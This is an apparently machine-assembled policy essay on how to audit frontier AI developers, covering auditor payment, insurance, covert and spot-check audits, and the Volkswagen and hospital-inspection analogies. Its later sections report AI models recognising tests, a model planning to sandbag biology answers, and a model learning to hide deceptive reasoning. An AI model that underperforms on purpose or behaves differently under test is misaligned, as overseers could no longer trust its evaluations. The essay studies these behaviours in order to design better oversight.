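The OpenAI investigation also shows why letting developers arrange and pay for assessments has some appeal. The agents' attack wound down around July 13. OpenAI and the researchers reached their agreement on July 29, and on-site work began that evening. A government agency that had to secure funding and invite bids would probably have taken much longer, and some of the evidence might have disappeared.

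Developers also know when a test will be most informative and which specialists it needs. The Frontier Model Forum describes them hiring outsiders for fields, including classified ones, in which their own staff lack expertise or data. Reviews of a test's design are most useful while the developer can still change the design, which favours assessors who work with the developer from early on. A company that creates a risk also has a stronger duty than taxpayers to pay for measuring it.

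The argument about cost supports making developers pay for audits, but not letting them choose the auditor. The arguments about speed and expertise do support some choice. However, a regulator could keep much of the speed and expertise by approving a list of specialists in advance and assigning one when a developer needs a quick assessment.

### Fees that do not depend on the result

The simplest reform is to make the client pay before the auditor reaches a conclusion. In 2008, the three main credit rating agencies agreed to do this in a deal with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, payment in advance removes an agency's incentive to inflate a rating, but issuers can still shop for a good rating because they can agree with the agency to keep a bad one private. Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer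 has paid for, and in their model the two rules together produce the best possible outcome.

Both rules have drawbacks. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully, so a regulator would also have to check its methods. In a version of the model where nobody can observe its effort, the agency does no useful work, and issuers who foresee this don't hire it. Payment in advance also doesn't stop an agency from going easy on a client to win its next contract.

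For AI, these rules would also weaken the incentive to test in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, because that incentive depends on the developer paying for a certificate only after a good result. Publishing every assessment would give a developer another reason not to commission any. Bolton and colleagues similarly find that issuers buy fewer ratings once they can't shop around for favorable ones. The two rules therefore suit a law that compels audits, as in Illinois, better than a voluntary scheme like California's.

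### Assigned auditors and pooled money

Assigning auditors, as in Gujarat, deals with both shading and shopping, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one or look for a second opinion. This would work even with few auditors, as long as the developer could not veto the assignment.

The main objections to random assignment are practical. A draw might send a biology specialist to judge a cyber-range exercise, and the developer would have to open its most sensitive systems to people it had not chosen. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes long. Koivula and Tlaie would instead require companies to change assessors after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that such a rule achieves little by itself, because an auditor that must leave one plant still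 wants a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They calculate that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a leading developer would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Ten million dollars would buy up to ten audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance.

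Under one proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would provide the first money for a fund to pay assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it. Assessors would then not depend on any single company for payment. But if contributions were voluntary, companies could still punish a strict fund by giving it less, and a developer that refused to join would escape its assessments. A compulsory levy would avoid both problems. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants could not reduce it.

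### An overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but have a non-profit body oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They write that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have relevant experience and a stake in how the market develops.

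Gujarat's regulator could already remove dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common, and it had no routine way to identify them. An overseer of AI auditors would likewise need to repeat some of their tests, which means hiring from the same small group of experts and getting the same access to developers' systems.

The overseer would also need funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding a separate scheme to study the quality of audits through contributions from AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. If AI companies paid for the overseer voluntarily, it would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

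### Mandatory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. Developers would still choose and pay the insurer that judges their risks, but the insurer would lose its own money if it judged them too leniently.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. An insurer covering it needs an annual premium of at least $10 million to break even. If the insurer understates the chance as 0.5% to win the client, and charges $5 million, it loses an average of $5 million a year, whereas an auditor that understated the risk by the same amount would still keep its fee.

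The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the insurer can pay. An insurer that goes bankrupt after paying $200 million has an expected cost of only $2 million a year, so it makes a profit at the $5 million premium, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. A regulator would have to require enough capital to cover a disaster. Koivula and Tlaie see a related difficulty, which is that AI risks, unlike car accidents, could affect many countries at once. Insurers also have few past cases from which to estimate how likely such events are.

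Under insurance, the developer would still choose what to learn. The premium falls linearly with the insurer's estimate of the chance of an accident, the kind of payoff Whitmeyer and Zhang assume, so an insurer that only watched the testing might see very little of it. But unlike the regulator in their model, an insurer can refuse cover to a developer that has not run a specified test. If the law makes cover compulsory, that refusal keeps the developer's AI model off the market.

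Insurance also depends on liability law, since an insurer has no reason to worry about harm its client cannot be sued for. The market may not be ready either, as some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly. If regulators allowed broad exclusions, an insurance mandate could require developers to buy cover that no company sells.

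## Audits the developer or the model does not know about

The outside investigators at OpenAI could examine only the records that the company supplied. An auditor can avoid this dependence by opening an ordinary user account and testing a released AI system without telling its developer. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that a regulator never does worse when it cannot see the developer's tests. This finding does not support covert audits, which hide the testing from the developer or the AI system rather than from the regulator.

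### Why the result does not carry over

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's analysis, the regulator gains because the developer gathers the evidence and cannot prove that it ran no tests. In a covert audit, an outsider gathers the evidence and passes it to the regulator, so the developer has no result to withhold and cannot keep the regulator ignorant by declining to test.

The regulator would learn just as much from the outsider's test if the developer knew about it beforehand, provided the developer could not affect the result.

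Covert audits therefore need a different justification, which is that a warned developer can change what the auditor tests, for example by tightening its safeguards for the week of the audit. If this got one failing system in five through an announced test, it would do as much damage as the dishonest auditor in the earlier example, who doubled the regulator's error. If it got every failing system through, the test would be worthless. But a secret tester usually sees less of the system. If it mistakenly passes one failing system in five as a result, the secret test is no better than an announced test that passes the same share. A covert audit is the better choice only if more failing systems would pass when the developer is warned than when the tester works in secret.

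A warned company may not need to change much. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study audits for discrimination, in which an auditor sends cases to a company's prediction system and compares the approval rates of two groups. To pass, a company that knows which cases belong to the audit must alter at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of cases in the smaller group.

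If 400 cases are split evenly between two groups and the gap between the groups' rates is 0.01 above the limit, changing two answers would bring it down to the limit. A cyber-range score just over a danger threshold would be similarly easy to lower.

The company may also work out what the auditor will look at, so an auditor who repeats the same queries gradually loses the benefit of secrecy. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. According to internal documents described in a Reuters report (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they found. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Reuters' finding that this barely reduced the total number of scam ads. Meta rejects a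 former employee's description of the practice as "regulatory theatre" and says the removals were part of genuine enforcement. Whatever Meta's motive, the regulators' searches became a poor guide to what other users saw.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. The company equipped nearly half a million cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants.

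Road measurements helped expose the difference. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, drove three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment over set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The ICCT, the research group that commissioned the work, reports in *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* that two of the three cars were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the federal emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

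A surprise visit to the laboratory would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software recognized the test procedure regardless of who ran it or whether the company had been warned. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. According to the government's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The road test caught the company because it did not follow that procedure.

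Regulators drew the same conclusion. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for such software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. In 2017 the European Union began to phase in emissions tests on real roads. The problem probably extended beyond one company. The ICCT reviewed tests of European diesels built before the EU's change and found suspicious emissions in at least 77% of results. It set its own thresholds for suspicion, so a high reading does not prove that a car contained illegal software.

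Three cars were enough to raise the alarm because the excess emissions were so large and mass-produced cars are much alike. Someone auditing an AI system would need far more tests to find a small change in behaviour. The system also normally runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it between questions, whereas a car stays the same while researchers drive it.

### Surprise inspections of hospitals

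Hospital inspections allow a more controlled comparison. Inspectors traditionally set the date 6 to 12 months ahead, and critics complain that hospitals make themselves look better than usual for the visit. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a randomised trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors, so each expected an inspection in the two days before it. Inspectors visited eleven hospitals on those days and the other twelve unannounced, about three months earlier.

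The inspectors used the same 113 indicators everywhere and made about 16,200 assessments. The hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of assessments when they knew the date and 96.0% when they didn't. The estimated rate was 0.6 percentage points lower without notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers also found no significant difference on the standards most critical to patient safety.

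The trial rules out the five-point difference that the researchers had expected, but not a smaller one that would still matter. Only 3.5% of assessments fell short at the announced inspections, so another 2.5 points would be a large increase.

The hospitals also had little reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. They acknowledge that managers who knew the date may have done nothing to prepare. A developer whose release depends on an audit has much more to gain from preparing.

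Other evidence suggests that hospitals do prepare when the result counts. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital over several years. Its performance rose steeply before an accreditation survey and dropped right after it, and the trend worsened on 48% of measures and improved on 4%. Because the study covered only one hospital and had no comparison group, something else could explain part of the pattern. Ehlers and colleagues also cite an Australian pilot in which more organisations looked likely to fail when surveyed at short notice than in their previous surveys.

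American hospital inspectors have arrived unannounced since 2006, and Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Even a surprise inspection can change behaviour once the inspectors arrive. Among patients on Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, 7.03% of those admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspection weeks overall, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero, and 0.38 points lower at major teaching hospitals. Infection rates and other measures of patient safety did not differ significantly.

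A surprise visit stops a hospital from preparing, but the staff still know that inspectors are there. The same is true when an AI auditor arrives unannounced at a developer's office. An auditor who tests the model through an ordinary account may never reveal that an audit took place.

### What an ordinary account can reveal

That secrecy limits auditors to shallow access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also fine-tune the AI model (train it further on their own data) and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. With white-box access, they can examine and alter its internal calculations. At each higher level, the developer also shares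 more information about training, safeguards and its own tests.

Even the lowest level of access gives testers much more than an ordinary account does, including versions of the model without safety training, the ability to switch off the filters on prompts and answers, a view of the model's written reasoning, and at least 20 working days for the tests. A secret tester has none of these. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can use only the public product cannot reliably find a model's full abilities, because the safeguards obscure them and usage limits may keep the sample too small. Such testers also cannot find a danger before the model is released.

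| | Ordinary account | Declared access |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After release | Before or after release |
| Safeguards | As customers meet them | On or off |
| Internal workings | Hidden | Visible at the higher levels |
| Company records and staff | Published material only | Documents and interviews, if the developer agrees |
| Version tested | The one served to that account | Possibly not the one released |
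| Developer's chance to tailor the answers | Small, unless it identifies the tester | Larger |
| Legal footing | The terms of service | A negotiated contract |

A covert audit is much better suited to checking safeguards than to measuring a model's raw ability. In the cyberattack case, a secret tester can find out whether the safeguards would stop a hacker who signed up today, but not how much damage the model could do if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model.

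An audit that requires deep access is hard to keep secret because the developer has to provide and protect that access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts types of access into the same three levels and describes the security risks, including model theft, tampering and leaks of evaluators' login details. The report draws on 39 experts and was published by the defence think tank RUSI with Google's support. It recommends familiar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Each precaution involves company staff, who then know that an audit is coming.

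Declared audits also often fall short of what is possible. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also note that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some major companies allow almost no outside access to unreleased models.

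One compromise is to tell the developer about the audit but hide the tests. The secure environments that Brundage and colleagues recommend would let an auditor use deep access without showing the developer the tests. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but only on small systems that no customers were using.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

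A secret tester normally accepts the same terms of service as any other customer. Checking whether an AI system will help with a cyberattack can look just like an attempt to carry one out. The developer may respond by closing the account or threatening legal action. An evaluator with a contract has written permission to test, but the developer helped write the contract.

A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create targeted ones, provided auditors follow established good practice. They also want someone to remain liable if a careless tester causes harm. For instance, a tester who gets a model to write working attack software would still have to store it safely.

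If testers had to notify the developer in advance to qualify for legal protection, the developer could treat their accounts differently, which could easily defeat the purpose of an undisclosed audit. A tester could instead register with a regulator and tell the developer only after the test. Protection from lawsuits would not be enough, because the developer's automated systems might still close the tester's account during the test. If the regulator had the account restored, the developer would learn who the tester was.

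A law could authorise a government agency to test AI products as an ordinary customer. The agency would get no deeper access than any other customer, but it would not have to rely on the developer's promise not to sue.

### Whether customers get the model the auditor tested

An auditor with full access before release may still certify something that customers never use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during 20 working days of testing. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the service changes even though the underlying model does not, because developers adjust the standing instructions, filters, tools and rules that route requests between models. A developer might relax a filter for some customers, or route requests differently at certain times of day.

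At the second of the four assurance levels, auditors would develop statistical signatures to check whether the audited and deployed models match. A simple version compares how often the two models give a particular answer to the same prompt. If the audited model gives it 70% of the time and the deployed one 60%, auditors would need about 360 answers from each to detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a difference of one percentage point, they would need about 33,000 answers from each. Auditors can do better by combining many prompts, especially ones on which similar models tend to differ.

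A match covers only the accounts and prompts that the auditor used. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines audit manipulation as changing the answers given to a regulator while leaving other users' answers alone. A developer doing this would pass any check run from the auditor's known account, so the auditor should collect the deployed model's answers through ordinary user accounts. The paper also proves that an auditor cannot rely on a public dataset to catch manipulation, because the developer can use the same data to make its answers look right. The auditor needs to know something about the correct answers that the developer does not.

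A mismatch can be harmless. For example, a new instruction to answer more briefly would change many responses without affecting safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially.

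*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which studies audits of bias in language models, suggests testing each of a provider's successive models for the same problem. The evidence can remain useful after any one version is replaced if the problem persists, as it did in the paper's data. The paper also warns that a provider can satisfy a fixed measure while the bias moves elsewhere. A standard cyber-range exercise that every auditor repeated would have the same weakness.

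### AI models that recognise tests

Even if the developer does not know about an audit, the AI model could still respond to features of the test itself, as Volkswagen's software did. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison and points out that a model only has to behave as if it were reasoning about the test; it does not need consciousness or desires.

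In one example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it plans to use 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means deliberately writing insecure code. The company releases it only if it passes every test. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances, it has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing.

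That confidence disappears if the assistant can recognise tests. The table extends the example to an assistant that recognises some tests and always behaves well in them.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of misalignment after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 47% |
| All | 50% |

The company can make up for moderate recognition by running more tests. When the assistant recognises all of them, more tests add nothing.

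Realistic tests help even against an assistant that chooses its behaviour strategically. If it cannot tell tests from real use and tries to produce as much insecure code as possible, its best strategy is to write insecure code in about one task in 1,000. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time and produces fewer than four insecure programs on average, counting the times it fails. An assistant that recognised every test could behave perfectly until its release and then write insecure code all 10,000 times.

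Evidence confirms that real AI models sometimes recognise tests, but individual cases do not show how often. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7 reasoned that it was being tested for readiness for release and planned to give some wrong biology answers so as not to score too high. It then reconsidered and submitted the correct ones. Writing in 2025, they considered models' scores on benchmarks of such awareness not particularly impressive, but expected steady improvement. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have shown a low rate of deception in tests partly because it recognised them.

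Models can also respond to who is watching. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that language models wrote more formally under observation, and that human observers had a stronger effect than AI observers. This is only indirect evidence about safety tests, because writing formally is not the same as behaving safely. But it gives auditors a reason to check whether automated and human-led tests produce the same results.

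A model's written reasoning can reveal that it has recognised a test, but the absence of any mention is weak evidence that it has not. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning and learned to hide the reasoning while continuing the behaviour. Evaluators with white-box access can also look for traces of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal calculations. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods have proved useful on models whose weights are public. A tester with an ordinary account cannot use them, but does test the real service with its usual instructions and filters, which removes some of the cues that a special test environment might give.

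### Deep audits with secret spot checks

Since announced and secret tests miss different things, a regulator could use both. An announced audit before release would examine the model's abilities and internal workings, and the company's records. After release, testers with ordinary accounts would check at unpredictable times whether the service still matched what the auditor had examined and whether its safeguards held.

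Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division that does not rely on secrecy. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and monitor the fast-changing service automatically. Secret accounts would make it harder for a developer to give the monitor a better service than its customers get.

Spot checks are harder to evade when the developer does not know their dates. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) sets out several schedules over 12 rounds, including a single audit, an audit every third round and four audits in randomly chosen rounds. If each round were a month, a developer that knew the four audit dates could weaken its safeguards in the other eight months without being caught. If the dates were random and secret, and a check always found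 the problem, the developer would have a 33% chance of being caught if it weakened its safeguards for one month and a 75% chance if it did so for three.

The same benchmark includes a schedule that starts with two audits and, after a suspicious result, switches to one every round. This saves money on developers with clean records. But a developer that avoided detection in the first two audits would face no more audits, so the regulator would still want some random checks.

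A regulator could publish how many checks it will make each year but conceal when it will make them and from which accounts. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that inspects whether AI companies have removed the influence of data that people asked them to delete. It finds that an auditor that hides how intensively it inspects has an information advantage but gets less for its money than one that announces it. This is plausibly because a high inspection rate can deter a company only if the company knows about it. If weaker safeguards saved a developer $500,000 a year and detection cost it $3 million, a known detection rate of one in six would remove the gain.

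An auditor can also keep part of a declared audit secret. Under the method of Godinot and colleagues, the company must answer a large set of questions, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique to retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which ones it took. If the 400 cases from the earlier example were a random tenth of a set of 4,000, then to be 95% sure of altering at least two of the 400, the company would have to alter about 46 answers instead of two. In practice it would have to alter still more, because it could not see how large the gap was in the hidden 400.

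The auditor might also know the true output for 20 of its 400 cases, perhaps from earlier queries through an ordinary account. If the company altered 46 answers and could not recognise those cases, the chance of catching it would rise from about 10% to about 20%. The method suits cheap automated questions better than cyber-range exercises, because few developers could run ten times as many exercises as the auditor needs.

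Unlike Herresthal's random inspections of the developer's own records, a spot check produces new evidence, so it works even if the developer keeps no records. But it covers only systems that outsiders can use. A developer may be running a more capable AI model inside the company, with fewer safeguards, and auditors using secret customer accounts would not find it.
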